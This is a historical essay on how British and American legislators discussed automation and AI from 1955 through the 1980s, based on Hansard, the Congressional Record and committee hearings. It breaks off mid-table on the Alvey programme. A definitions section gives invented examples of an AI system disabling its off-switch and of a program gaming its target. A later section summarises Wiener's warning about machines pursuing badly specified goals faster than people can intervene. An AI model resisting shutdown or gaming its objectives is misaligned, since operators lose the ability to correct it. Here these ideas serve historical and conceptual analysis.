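# How legislators have talked about AI since the 1950s: debate records as evidence of official thinking

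## Legislative records and how to read them as evidence

Legislatures keep written records of their debates. Hansard covers the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords in the United Kingdom, and the Congressional Record covers the Senate and the House of Representatives in the United States. Committees in both countries also question ministers, officials and outside experts, and usually publish the transcripts.

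Members of these bodies have discussed machines that do the work of human minds since at least February 1955, some months before a group of American researchers coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" (AI). The transcripts show what lawmakers thought such machines could do, what harm they expected and whether they believed people would stay in charge. Readers can also use them to date the arrival of the idea that an AI system might act against the wishes of its operators, who would then be unable to correct or stop it. But the value of a sentence in an official volume as evidence depends on whether it came from a witness, a minister or a member with no support, and, in the American case, on whether anyone spoke it at all.

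### How the records are made

Hansard's staff produce a "substantially verbatim" report, leaving out repetitions and correcting obvious mistakes. Erskine May, the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, says the edited text "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) quotes that definition and collects exceptions. In 2008 the Speaker, who chairs the Commons, removed a shouted remark that Hansard may have attributed to the wrong member. Wartime censors cut security details from speeches. In 1966 a Chancellor of the Exchequer struck out some words about farmers, and the Speaker and the editor restored them in the bound volume. Feldman considers outright removals rare. They have also affected heckles and secrets more than arguments, so a printed speech is good evidence of what a member argued.

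Hansard also prints questions to ministers. A member asks an oral question in the chamber and can press the minister further, while a written question gets only a written answer. Hansard (1955) records an oral exchange on 8 February in which Arthur Skeffington asked what the government was doing to create "a fully automatic factory". Reginald Bevins, a junior minister, replied that the National Physical Laboratory was experimenting with electronic computers and with the electronic control of machine tools. Short exchanges like this are useful because they show what position a government stated on a particular date.

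The Congressional Record calls for more caution because it includes speeches that members never delivered. House rules require a substantially verbatim account and allow members to make only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to their spoken remarks. But members can obtain leave to "revise and extend" those remarks. Under the rules in House Practice's *Congressional Record* (2024), substantive additions must appear in a distinctive typeface, and a separate part of the Record, Extensions of Remarks, holds undelivered speeches, articles and letters. The custom of printing undelivered speeches goes back to 1852 or earlier.

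The typeface helps only with recent decades. Printers began to mark unspoken speeches in 1978, according to McKinney's *An Overview of the Congressional Record and Its Predecessor Publications* (2002), so readers cannot tell whether a member delivered an earlier speech. McGill University's guide *Congressional Record* points out that printers have not always followed the rule since. A 1964 speech on automation may therefore never have been spoken, though it still shows what the member wanted on record.

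The Record comes out first in a daily edition and then, years later, in a bound edition with different page numbers. From 1954 to 1966, the years of the automation debates, the bound edition omitted inserted material that had no bearing on the day's proceedings, such as reprinted articles and speeches by executive officials. A researcher who consults only the bound volumes will miss some of what members thought worth reprinting, although McKinney notes that the bound index still lists the omitted material.

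Congressional hearings, at which committee members question invited witnesses, have their own transcripts. In the House, witnesses generally file written testimony in advance, summarise it aloud and then take questions, with five minutes for each member who wants to ask any (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2015). The published volume may also include charts, letters from people who never appeared, and written answers to follow-up questions, so a striking phrase in it may come from a document that nobody read aloud.

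Several people edit congressional hearing transcripts before publication. In 1983 the House voted 409 to 0 to investigate claims of tampering. The House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct's *Investigation of Alleged Improper Alterations of House Documents* (1983) found that reporters routinely "smoothed" testimony by correcting its grammar and syntax, and that most members and staff did not know this. Members and witnesses then edited their own pages. The committee upheld one of eleven allegations, that a staff member had made numerous unauthorised changes to a 1982 hearing on the Environmental Protection Agency. The printed volume quotes Representative Walker as saying "I am not willing to take part in reasonable hearings", but the "not" had been added. The committee also compared a sample of transcripts with tapes and found no pattern of altered meanings. Hearing transcripts are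 therefore reliable on the whole, but when an argument depends on one word, it is worth checking a recording or the witness's own written statement.

The British counterpart is the select committee, a group of members who take oral and written evidence on a subject and then agree a report with findings and recommendations. New transcripts come with a caution. For example, the transcript of a session on 25 February 2026, part of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), has a notice that neither members nor witnesses have had the chance to correct it and that they have 14 days to send corrections.

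Unlike all of these records, bills are not improvised. Drafters choose the words, and the definitions in a bill show what its sponsors took AI to be. The Congressional Record does not generally print bills when members introduce them, but since 1971 Senate sponsors have frequently added the full text to their opening statements.

### Degrees of official adoption

In a legislature's record, an official conception of AI is a view that members or ministers adopt, to varying degrees, in their own statements, committee reports or bills, rather than one that a witness put to them.

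A witness's warning proves little more than that the lawmakers in the room heard it. A member's speech shows that one politician thought the idea worth stating in public. A minister's answer is stronger evidence because it gives the government's position. Members of Congress cannot hold office in the administration, so the nearest American equivalent is testimony from an administration official. A committee's finding does not bind the government, but members, usually from more than one party, had to agree on its wording. A clause in a bill states the idea as a proposed rule, with definitions and duties, which becomes law once the legislature passes it.

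A newly introduced bill is little stronger evidence of official thinking than a member's speech, however firm its language, because almost any member can introduce one. On 9 November 1955 an MP, R. Edwards, presented a bill to set up a permanent committee on the consequences of "automation and electronic devices" for industry and agriculture. Hansard (1955) lists nine supporters, among them James Callaghan, a future prime minister. On that day the bill was evidence of what ten members wanted, but not of what the Commons or the government thought. A bill becomes stronger evidence of official thinking only as committees and chambers approve it.

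How far a statement is evidence of official thinking depends partly on whom the speaker represents. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, appeared as a witness before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 but spoke for the government, so the remark that "we should not think of this as some radically new magical thing" counts as a ministerial position. When the MP Chi Onwurah replied that the technology's impacts were new, that was one member's view. Neither statement is a finding of the committee, although both appear in a document published under its name.

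Legislative records omit much of what shapes such statements. Narayan told the committee about meetings in New Delhi with the Indian government and with ministers from Australia, France and Norway. The transcript shows that the meetings took place but gives only the minister's summary of the mood. Private briefings by companies, officials and campaigners are usually even harder to trace. The record also can't show motives. A member who warns of job losses may fear for constituents, want to embarrass the government or be reading from a trade union's brief, and the printed words would be the same.

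Silence is the hardest part of a debate record to interpret. In a House of Lords debate on automation on 23 October 1956, an opposition peer observed that only one lord had spoken from the government benches, and saw "no significance" in this. The remark may have been true or merely polite, and Hansard (1956) does not show which. Nor do debate records show whether a member's silence is significant when that member sits through decades of debate without mentioning AI.

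### Four concerns and misalignment

Most of the worries lawmakers have voiced about intelligent machines fall under four headings. A fifth term, misalignment, refers to a possible cause of the fourth. The example sentences below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Invented sentence from a speech |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Machines will take over people's work | "If a machine can keep the ledgers, what becomes of the four hundred clerks in my constituency?" |
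| Delegation | People will hand machines decisions that people should make | "I do not want a computer deciding which prisoners go free." |
| Malfunction | A machine will fail or err while doing what its makers built it to do | "One faulty circuit could turn a flock of geese into a bomber raid." |
| Loss of control | An AI system will act against its operators' wishes, and they will be unable to correct or stop it | "By the time the engineers reach for the switch, the system may have made sure that it no longer works." |
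| Misalignment | The aims an AI system pursues differ from those its makers intended | "We asked the program to shorten the waiting list, and it learned to strike off the patients." |

Speakers seldom distinguish between delegation, loss of control and malfunction, so a reader needs tests for the borderline cases. With delegation, people could still take the decision back. For example, a government that lets a computer decide on parole this year can return the work to a parole board next year. Loss of control begins when operators try to take the decision back and the system prevents them. A radar computer that mistakes geese for bombers is malfunctioning, even if the mistake might start a war, because it is failing at its task and has no aim of its own.

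Misalignment and loss of control can also occur separately. The managers of the misaligned hospital program in the table could turn it off. And a speaker may describe a runaway machine at length without mentioning its aims or where they came from. If a record merged the two, readers could not tell when lawmakers began to explain loss of control by misalignment as well as fear it.

### Changing vocabulary

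A search for "artificial intelligence" misses most of the early material. Edwards's bill used the phrase "automation and electronic devices", and Skeffington's question referred to "a fully automatic factory". In December 1955 Commander Maitland asked the Treasury about "the electronic device named Leo", a computer that the catering firm Lyons used for office work. The Chancellor's answer referred to "electronic computers" (Hansard, 1955). The next year Lord Hailsham, replying for the government in the Lords, said that people commonly called the digital computer the "electronic brain", a name he found rather more attractive. Later terms include "cybernation", used in the 1960s for automation by computer, and "expert system", popular in the 1980s for a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists.

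Peers in the 1956 Lords debate disagreed about what "automation" meant. Lord Macdonald of Gwaenysgor, who opened the debate, said it was simply mechanisation "carried a step further" (Hansard, 1956). Another peer thought the difference important because human beings looked after machines under mechanisation, whereas other machines did so under automation. A search hit for "automation" can therefore refer to anything from a transfer line in a car works to a digital computer.

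"Control" and "alignment" cause the opposite problem. Both are ordinary words that legislators have long used, so a search for them brings up price controls, arms control, railway routes and the harmonising of trade rules. They are useful search terms only when paired with a second term, such as "computer" or "machine", in the same passage.

Newer software partly solves this problem. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has built a tool for civil servants that finds passages of Hansard close in meaning to a query, even if they share none of its words. It does this by converting the passages and the query into strings of numbers and comparing them. According to DSIT's *Parlex*, however, the tool's collection of debates starts in 2020, so researchers still have to learn the terms used in the earlier decades, when the vocabulary changed most.

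### Collections, gaps and scanning errors

In 1967 a member asked whether a computer might help the House of Commons Library find information. Sydney Silverman answered that using one to search Hansard for members was "not even practicable at this stage of computer development" (Hansard, 1967). He added that members' interests ranged so widely that it was extremely hard to devise a suitable computer language, and that this, rather than money, was the greatest immediate difficulty.

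Two free websites now make Hansard searchable. Historic Hansard covers 1803 to 2005, and the current Hansard site runs from the early nineteenth century to the present. Most of the text from before 2010 comes from scans of bound volumes and contains scanning errors. In the debate of October 1956, "logical" appears as "log cal" and "who" as "wino", and many speakers' names are missing. An exact search misses words that the scan has garbled, without warning. The current site also does not allow searches of historical material by member. Hansard stopped publishing written answers in October 2014, and those from 2010 to 2014 may survive only on an older site. A separate parliamentary database of written questions takes over from 2014.

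In the United States the main free collection is GovInfo, run by the Government Publishing Office (GPO). By 2020 it held the bound Congressional Record from 1873 to 2001, some months between 2001 and 2005, and from 2005 almost to the present. Its coverage of hearings is much thinner. *Congressional Hearings* offers selected hearings from 1995 onwards, and which ones appear depends on the committee. Most take between two months and two years to be published.

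GPO is slowly digitizing older hearings. It has announced the scanning of more than 1,300, dating back to 1958. GPO's *Digitizing the United States Congressional Hearings* describes a longer-term plan to reach back to the 41st Congress (1869 to 1871), and the office is still asking for missing volumes. Commercial databases fill some of the gaps. HeinOnline has the complete bound Record and a table that matches many of its pages to those of the daily edition, and ProQuest sells access to a large collection of hearings. ProQuest's *Committee Hearings* acknowledges that some sessions will still be missing because committees never published them. A GovInfo search that returns nothing for a 1960s hearing is therefore only weak evidence that the hearing never took place.

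### A search, step by step

The Lords debate of 23 October 1956 is an obvious place to look for evidence of whether peers then feared that machines would escape human control.

The search starts with words used at the time ("automation", "electronic brain", "computer" and "robot"), followed by "control", "controlled" and "controls". Scanning errors may have garbled any of these words, so it is wise to read the whole speeches around the hits rather than rely on the highlighted lines.

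Most of the promising search hits have to be discarded once they are read in context. Lord Crook, a former trade union official, mentioned "robots" in a speech, but he was reporting workers' fear that automation would turn them into robots. "Control" refers to the people who control capital or to the automatic control of industrial processes. An opposition peer defined automation as "machines being attended to and controlled by other machines" and said that this raised considerations with very wide social and economic repercussions. The peer went on to explain that the worries were the speed of the change, the supply of people with enough skill, and what workers would do with so much spare time. Without that explanation, the definition could pass for an early warning about loss of control.

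Researchers who work with thousands of speeches at once meet the same difficulty. In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar describes searching British debates from 2015 to 2022. Whole speeches included a lot of unrelated text, since many members mentioned AI only in passing. Using single sentences removed the unrelated text but also the context, so Pretnar Žagar had to keep going back to the originals.

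The next step is to assign each passage to a speaker, which requires evidence from the debate itself where the scan has lost the names. Lord Chorley later credited Lord Crook with advice about consulting workers, which identifies Crook's speech. Lord Hailsham is identifiable because he spoke as the minister responsible for the Royal Navy. The peer who spoke of "other machines" called Lord Macdonald a "noble friend" and sat opposite the government benches, which is enough to cite the speaker as "an opposition peer". Naming that peer requires the printed volume, and it is better to leave the name blank until then than to guess.

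An entry's weight as evidence depends on both the speaker and the concern. The opposition peer's remarks on redundancy and retraining are classified as a member's speech about displacement. Hailsham also addressed displacement, telling the House that neither the government nor either side of industry believed automation to be "a process to be feared". His answer is stronger evidence of official thinking because he spoke as a minister, even though he had only just taken office and disclaimed any expertise in the subject.

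A null result needs as much detail as a hit. A sound entry for the peer's speech would give the chamber, the date and the starting time of 4.55 p.m., name the scanned text in Historic Hansard as the source, and state that a full reading found no concern that machines would resist correction or shutdown. That entry would cover only the one speech, and a researcher would have to read every contribution to the debate to say the same of the whole debate. To say it of Parliament in 1956, the researcher would need to list the terms and spellings tried, the collection and dates searched, the columns or volumes missing from the collection, and the number of hits discarded as irrelevant. Even then, the researcher could conclude only that the search found no such concern in that year's published debates, since peers and ministers may have raised it in private.

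## Automation and the "electronic brain", 1955 to 1966

In the mid-1950s British and American legislators discussed computers as one part of automation, alongside the machines that moved engine parts down a production line and the instruments that ran oil refineries. Nearly all welcomed automation. They worried most about what would happen to the workers it displaced, and almost as much about a shortage of engineers.

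### Questions and a bill in the Commons

On 8 February 1955, Arthur Skeffington asked a question about a fully automatic factory. When he heard that the National Physical Laboratory was experimenting with computers, he pointed to American progress and asked for extra funds. Reginald Bevins, the junior minister, replied that the real limit was the difficulty of finding highly specialised staff. Another member, Woodburn, said that Edinburgh was doing similar work and that Britain was not at all behind the United States. Nobody mentioned jobs in the exchange as printed in Hansard (1955).

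The government's own effort was small. According to a written answer of 8 March in Hansard (1955), eight scientific staff at the laboratory worked on clerical and industrial uses of computers. They studied large-scale accountancy, mathematical problems from the aircraft industry and the control of machine tools. By August 1957 government departments had ten computers, all doing mathematical or scientific work, and expected five more that financial year. One member, whose name is missing from the online text of Hansard (1957), asked ministers to make sure that nobody used the machines to compile "vast amounts of useless statistics".

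Employment came up on 1 November 1955, when an MP named Beswick asked for a British study of automation similar to one by a committee of the US Congress, which had taken evidence in October. Watkinson, answering for the Ministry of Labour, declined. He said the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research (DSIR) was already studying the technical side, and that between employers and unions "the question is solving itself quite satisfactorily". Beswick objected that these inquiries were too narrow because they left out the effect on the country's financial structure. Watkinson suggested raising that with the National Joint Advisory Council, an official body on labour questions (Hansard, 1955).

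Eight days later R. Edwards presented the bill for a permanent committee on automation and electronic devices. Hansard (1955) lists the supporters as Robens, Callaghan, Warbey, D. Jones, Lee, S. Silverman, Ellis Smith, Baird and Hunter. The committee would have reported on "social, educational, cultural, and economic needs and consequences", a much wider remit than the DSIR's. The wording implies that automation would go ahead and need watching, and it includes no proposal to restrict any machine.

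Ministers continued to treat automation as a matter for industry. In May 1956 a member asked for an estimate of how many workers' jobs it might affect. Iain Macleod, the Minister of Labour, replied that the number was impossible to forecast and that automation would probably continue to be gradual (Hansard, 1956).

### The Lords debate of October 1956

The Department of Scientific and Industrial Research published its report on automation in March 1956. Lord Macdonald of Gwaenysgor, a former coal miner, opened the Lords debate of 23 October by asking what the government meant to do about it. Seven peers spoke, only two of them from the government side.

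Viscount Hall, another former miner, made the boldest claims for computers. He said that the Lyons computer LEO, working 80 hours a week on payrolls, could save the work of more than 600 clerks and would pay for itself by displacing only 50. Britain then had about 2¼ million clerks. Hall also thought that manufacturing might be completely automated well within twenty years (Hansard, 1956). Lord Crook, the former union official, expected much slower change, citing official figures which suggested that industry and commerce could get no more than twenty computers in the next two years. Replying for the government, Lord Hailsham said that computers would process business information and help to control complex manufacturing. He expected smaller firms to hire time on a computer, because one could cost £500,000.

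These were descriptions of a very fast clerk or a regulator of machinery, and the argument was about the people who used to do the work. Hall recalled that machines had destroyed the skill of the old coal miners, and said that employers or the government must look after displaced workers over forty. Lord Bennett of Edgbaston, who had spent fifty years supplying the motor industry, thought that craftsmanship had moved from making articles to making the machines that made them. He had walked round chemical works where he had to search for a worker, but he said that the men who built such plants were now busy building more, and he predicted a shortage of suitable labour rather than a surplus. Lord Greenhill shared the worry about skills and doubted whether the population contained enough able people. He was almost certainly the peer who defined automation as machines controlled by other machines,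 since Hailsham credited him in his reply with the points about education and leisure made in the same speech.

Most of the proposed remedies concerned industrial relations. Crook wanted employers to consult their workers early, give long notice of changes and compensate those they dismissed, as companies already did for directors who lost their posts. Macdonald asked for a scheme to stop the burden of the transition falling on a few thousand people. Hailsham agreed that management had the first duty to plan ahead, and pointed to the Minister of Labour's existing powers to retrain and move workers. He said only that talks with employers and unions had not yet reached the stage of legislation on notice periods. The government's largest commitment was to start £70 million of technical college building within five years (Hansard).

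Macdonald also described automation as a contest with the Soviet Union. He said Britain was in an "automation race" as well as an armaments race. A country that won the automation race might "win through entirely", he argued, because a fall in British living standards would help the Communists. Lord Chorley had just toured Soviet factories, including a Moscow plant where raw steel went in at one end and came out as boxed ball-bearings. He warned against thinking of Russians as poor technicians, but hoped that their growing prosperity would make peace easier.

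### Machines "which can think"

On 1 May 1959 the Commons debated automation for less than an hour, on a motion from Frederick Lee, probably the Lee who had supported Edwards's bill. Austen Albu, speaking from the opposition front bench, went further than any peer had in 1956. He said the significant change of the century was the arrival of "machines or instruments which can think". These had taken over much of the perceiving, calculating and decision-making that people used to do, he argued, and so would affect many more kinds of worker than machines that only supplied power.

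Albu was saying plainly that machines were making decisions, and he presented this as good news. On the mass-production line, he said, the worker had been turning into the slave of the machine, as in Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*. An automatic plant reversed this, because its workers watched, adjusted and repaired the equipment instead of keeping pace with it. He was referring to decisions made in chemical plants and oil refineries, where instruments kept a process running.

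Lee was more worried because American production had recovered almost to its peak after a recession, yet about 4.7 million Americans were still out of work. Macleod, still Minister of Labour, answered that American unemployment had been far higher in 1937, at 7.7 million, when industry was technically less efficient. He also cited a government survey in which firms expected to need fewer unskilled labourers and more technicians, but foresaw no severe cut in their overall workforces.

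Macleod nevertheless accepted Lee's motion, and the House agreed to it without a vote. The resolution calls on the government for "an intensive study of the probable consequences" of automation and for periodic reports to the public (Hansard, 1959). A resolution of the whole House is stronger evidence of official thinking than any of the speeches. This one justifies the study by the need to ensure that "fears of heavy unemployment" did not stop workers accepting the new methods, and it does not mention thinking machines.

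### The Patman hearings of 1955

A subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report (later the Joint Economic Committee) held the American inquiry that Beswick wanted to copy. Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, chaired the subcommittee, which heard more than twenty witnesses over nine days and reported on 25 November. The Joint Committee's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) calls the hearings Congress's first recognition of automation.

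Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), gave the most pessimistic forecast. He described an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once needed 117, and predicted that whole plants and offices would be run by "electronic control mechanisms". According to Time's *Automation*, he said the country would drift into mass unemployment unless the government began to plan. But no union witness opposed automation itself, and the unions generally expected it to shorten the working week.

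Witnesses from business, by contrast, expected the working week to shorten very little because customers would want so many new products. Some predicted a shortage of labour. The business witnesses included the president of General Electric, a vice-president of Ford and John Diebold, a consultant on automation, although the report does not attribute any particular opinion to Diebold.

The scientists talked mostly about education. Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, said the country already lacked engineers and scientists and that the Soviet Union was training more of them. A. V. Astin, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, put much of the blame on the low pay of high-school teachers.

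The members adopted parts of each group's evidence. They rejected the scale of Reuther's forecast, finding that automation would directly involve only a small fraction of the workforce. But they accepted the unions' case on behalf of displaced workers, especially the middle-aged, and recommended that companies count retraining as a cost against the savings from automation. They called the shortage of scientists and skilled workers their most disturbing finding. They saw no need for major new economic legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to high employment. The report also says that the members passed over some differences of emphasis to reach agreement, so some may have held sharper views than its mild tone suggests.

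The subcommittee was optimistic and rather vague about what computers could do. It expected them to multiply "man's ability to do mental work", citing better weather forecasts and airline reservations. But the members also wrote that the country was on the threshold of an industrial age whose significance nobody could predict, and they refused to dismiss automation as merely more mechanisation.

### From unemployment to a national commission

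The subcommittee was calm about automation, but it noted that the technology was arriving in prosperous times and that a recession could make adjustment much more painful. By 1963 senators thought something like this had happened. On 25 July Jacob Javits and eight colleagues introduced a resolution whose opening finding called the readjustment of displaced workers "a major problem facing the Nation", particularly given unemployment at the time. It proposed a presidential commission of employers, union representatives, experts and officials. Besides jobs, the commission was to study the effects of technological change on communities, families, social structure and "human values", though the resolution does not specify what might threaten those values.

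Philip Hart introduced a rival bill in November with a different main concern, that the country made too little use of its technology. He wanted a commission to find ways of applying new technology, especially the results of federally funded research, to the unmet needs of communities. The commission would also have examined the effect on the demand for labour.

By the summer of 1964, a Senate subcommittee under Joseph Clark had four such proposals before it and had already heard about 26 witnesses. On 6 July it heard from the Secretaries of Commerce and Labor. Clark said the subcommittee hoped to "distill" the right kind of bill from their testimony. He also wanted the commission to consider how disarmament might affect employment. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) reproduces the proposals alongside letters from business groups and unions.

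Congress approved the law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress on 5 August 1964, and President Johnson signed it two weeks later. Concern about displacement had moved from a committee finding to a statute, further than it went in the British record. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), records that the members met for two days a month from January 1965. They submitted the report in February 1966.

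### Wiener's warning

Between the Commons debate and the American commission, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a very different reason to worry about automatic machines. Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), an excerpt from his book on the subject, described the fast computer as "an ideal central nervous system to an apparatus for automatic control". Sensors would measure what the machinery was doing, and the computer would adjust it. Two years later he wrote that automatic machines, like nervous systems, "make decisions on the basis of decisions they made in the past" (quoted in Smith, *Late great engineers Norbert Wiener*).

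In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener disputed the comforting belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and so will always remain under their command. He replied that some programs learned from experience, including one that had learned to beat its author at draughts.

Wiener then argued that people who understand a machine's actions in principle may still work too slowly to notice a mistake before the machine has finished. If they cannot step in, they must be sure from the start that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want, and not something that merely resembles it. He compared such machines to the sorcerer's apprentice's enchanted broom, which keeps fetching water because the apprentice does not know how to stop it. His modern example was a machine that learns strategy from war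 games. If the rules for scoring a victory left out what the country cared about, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points.

The argument combines misalignment with loss of control. A badly chosen purpose is dangerous because the operators cannot correct it in time, even if the machine has no will of its own.

### Whether the warning reached the record

The table shows the results of a search for Wiener's name and three popular terms. The British records searched were the Lords debate of 1956, the Commons debate of 1959 and the shorter exchanges of 1955 to 1957. The American records were the Patman subcommittee's report and the opening pages of the 1964 hearing, which contain Clark's introduction and the text of Javits's resolution.

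| Term | British debates, 1955 to 1959 | American documents, 1955 and 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | None | None |
| "Electronic brain" | Hailsham, 1956: a popular name for the digital computer | None |
| "Thinking machine" | No exact match, but Albu spoke in 1959 of machines "which can think" | Patman subcommittee, 1955: industry should not pass on the problems its "thinking machines" create |
| "Robot" | Crook, 1956: workers' fear that they would become robots | None |

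None of these hits expresses a fear that a machine will escape its operators' control. The Patman subcommittee put "thinking machines" in quotation marks and associated the phrase with the boasts of the people who built them. It complained that these people left government and labour to deal with the unemployed. Newspapers used the same vocabulary in a similar way. A May 1956 *Daily Mail* editorial, quoted in the socialist article *Don’t be sidetracked by automation*, explained "fear of the robot" as the fear of redundancy.

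The absence of Wiener's name is weak evidence that legislators ignored him. All the British debates in the search took place before the 1960 essay, although his books were already in print. A web search found no Hansard debate that names him, but such searches miss a great deal. The search did not cover the 657-page transcript of the 1955 US hearings (catalogued under the Joint Committee on the Economic Report), the testimony of 1963 and 1964, or the Congressional Record, any of which could mention him.

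One of Wiener's engineering ideas, feedback, did reach Congress without his name. The Patman subcommittee thought that the essential element in modern automation was feedback, in which electronic sensors pass information back so that a machine can correct itself. This reassured the members, who expected electronics to increase "our ability to control machines", whereas Wiener's essay explained how operators could lose that ability.

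Several British speakers talked about a loss of power, meaning the power of workers. Crook said that people elsewhere, by which he meant employers, could make decisions without a worker's knowledge that changed the rest of that worker's life. Lee told the Commons that machines would "determine the pace of production" and that workers would have little influence over it. He was explaining why incentive bonuses would become obsolete, though the remark sounds close to Wiener. When Hailsham assured the Lords that automatic factories would not spread faster than "we can control or absorb", he was talking about how quickly industry would adopt them.

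The scope of the American inquiry may also have kept worries like Wiener's out of the report. Patman's subcommittee was studying civilian employment and considered defence applications only indirectly, so it had little reason to ask about machines that might act in war before anyone could intervene.

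## AI as a research budget and an industrial race, 1973 to 1990

In 1970s Britain, "artificial intelligence" meant a field of university research, and officials had to decide whether to keep funding it. After Japan started a national project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer, ministers in London and at least one committee chairman in Washington began to treat advanced computing, including AI, as a race their country might lose.

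### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, helped pay for a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh in the 1960s. By the early 1970s the council was concerned that British AI research was not delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), and the Edinburgh researchers were quarrelling over administration and access to computers. Meanwhile the council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. The American computer scientist John McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked for an outside opinion to help decide on them.

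The opinion came from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for work on fluids. His *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) surveyed the whole field, and the council published it in 1973 with replies from other scientists. Lighthill said he had spent two months reading the literature and was describing how AI looked to a lay person.

*AI in the UK* (House of Lords, 2018) summarises Lighthill's argument in an appendix on past government policy. Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, which built machines to replace people in particular tasks; computer models of the brain, which served neurobiology; and "robot-building", by which he meant making devices that mimicked a range of human functions without replacing anyone "in any useful sphere of human activity". He doubted that AI research would achieve much in the next 25 years, and thought that nobody would build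 an intelligent, general-purpose system in the twentieth century, if ever. He said research would have a better chance if it stayed close to the field that would use it.

Stuart Sutherland of Sussex and Donald Michie of Edinburgh disagreed. They wanted to call the robot work basic research and argued that it deserved heavy investment if British AI was to compete with the rest of the world. Scientists were therefore citing international competition as a reason to fund AI ten years before ministers did, but they were addressing a funding council.

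AI researchers associate the report with the first "AI winter", when support for their work fell. Yet a small search of Hansard for 1973 and 1974 found no mention of it. One likely reason is that the council divided its own budget among the sciences, so no minister needed to bring a decision about AI to Parliament. The only reference to Lighthill by name that turned up was on 19 November 2018, when Viscount Hanworth told the Lords of the "aspersion" that Lighthill had arrested the development of AI in Britain (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) reprints the speech).

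### The earliest use found

The earliest use of "artificial intelligence" found in Hansard is in a written question of 3 July 1979. Ian Lloyd asked the education secretary to encourage the Science Research Council to re-evaluate AI research at universities and other institutions. Macfarlane, answering for the government, said the council regularly assessed its support and had just begun a review of the AI work relevant to robotics (Hansard, 1979). Answering another question from Lloyd that day, Macfarlane put the council's support for robotics at about £750,000.

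Both men used the phrase for a kind of research that a public body might fund. Lloyd's request for a "reevaluation" suggests that he thought the field was undervalued, perhaps because of the Lighthill report, which he did not mention. Earlier uses may well exist, since the search did not cover Hansard's full text. It also did not cover Congress, so the 1979 date is not evidence of when American legislators took up the term.

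### Japan's project and the Alvey programme

Ministers had worried about foreign competition in computing before Japan's project began. In August 1978 an education minister, Gordon Oakes, told the Commons that if Britain did not take full advantage of computers, "our competitors abroad will" (*1978 Speech on Computer Macrosystems*). In November 1981 members debated a motion that called information technology a "sunrise industry" and the major source of jobs and prosperity for the 1980s (Hansard, *Information Technology*, 1981).

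This general worry came to focus on a specific rival, Japan's Fifth Generation project. Its planners wanted a computer that could solve problems on its own and was easy for ordinary people to use. In July 1982 a British industry minister, Butcher, told the Commons that the phrase "Fifth Generation" had been coined in Japan and that Britain supported the same technologies "in a rather fragmentary way" (Hansard, 1982). He had appointed a committee of industrialists and academics, led by John Alvey, to advise him, and it reported that September.

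Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced on 28 April 1983 that the government had accepted a five-year programme of joint research by companies, universities and government laboratories, costing about £350 million. Universities would do £50 million of the work at the state's expense. Companies would do the other £300 million and pay half of it, leaving the government to pay around £200 million in total. Alvey's committee had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects, but Jenkin thought that companies with so little of their own money at stake would lose interest in selling the results. The departments involved would pay the government's share from their existing budgets (Hansard, 1983).

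The programme covered software engineering, advanced chips, "man-machine interfaces" and "intelligent knowledge-based systems". British researchers had coined the last phrase as their own name for AI. It referred to systems that use inference to apply stored knowledge to a task. Jenkin did not say "artificial intelligence", so a search for that term would miss the most important British government statement on AI in these years.

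Members complained that the plan was late and too small. John Garrett, replying for the opposition, said Japanese interest in British research had alerted the government to the issue, and that ministers had then taken eight months to respond. Tam Dalyell called out "Window dressing". Kenneth Warren, on the government side, thought that British research was at least ten years ahead of what the Japanese wanted from it and that the weakness was in marketing. When Bob Cryer asked whether the programme was an admission that the free market had failed, Jenkin answered that the government had always seen a role for itself.

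In the Lords the same afternoon, Lord Avebury asked how much Japan was spending and whether Britain might co-operate with it on particular projects. Lord Trefgarne, for the government, had no reliable figures beyond those in Alvey's report. He did not rule out future co-operation, but said that Japan was "making a major national initiative" and that Britain had to respond (Hansard, 1983). Because he and Jenkin both spoke as ministers, their view of advanced computing as a race with Japan counts as the government's. The opposition shared that view.

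The race also changed how members talked about jobs. In the automation debates they had feared that machines would displace workers. Jenkin told the Commons that hundreds of thousands of future jobs would depend on information technology, and in February 1984 Don Dixon moved a motion that tied "the jobs of British people" to modernising old industries and developing new ones (Hansard, 1984). Both worried more about Britain having too little of the new technology than too much.

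### What the programme promised

The Lords discussed the programme's progress on 18 January 1984. The Earl of Bessborough, who opened the debate, described six projects then under study (Hansard, 1984).

| Lead organisation | Proposed system |
|---|---|
| ICL | A better service for members of the public dealing with complicated legislation, developed with the social security department |
| GEC | "Design to Product": a design goes in at one end and a finished product comes out at the other, with little human intervention |
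| Racal | Mobile information terminals for drivers and businessmen |
| Marconi Avionics | Machines to replace people under water in inspecting and maintaining offshore oil and gas installations |
| Scicon | An intelligent alarm system for industry, defence and medicine, which might lead to a "thinking" computer |
| Plessey | A word processor driven entirely by the human voice |

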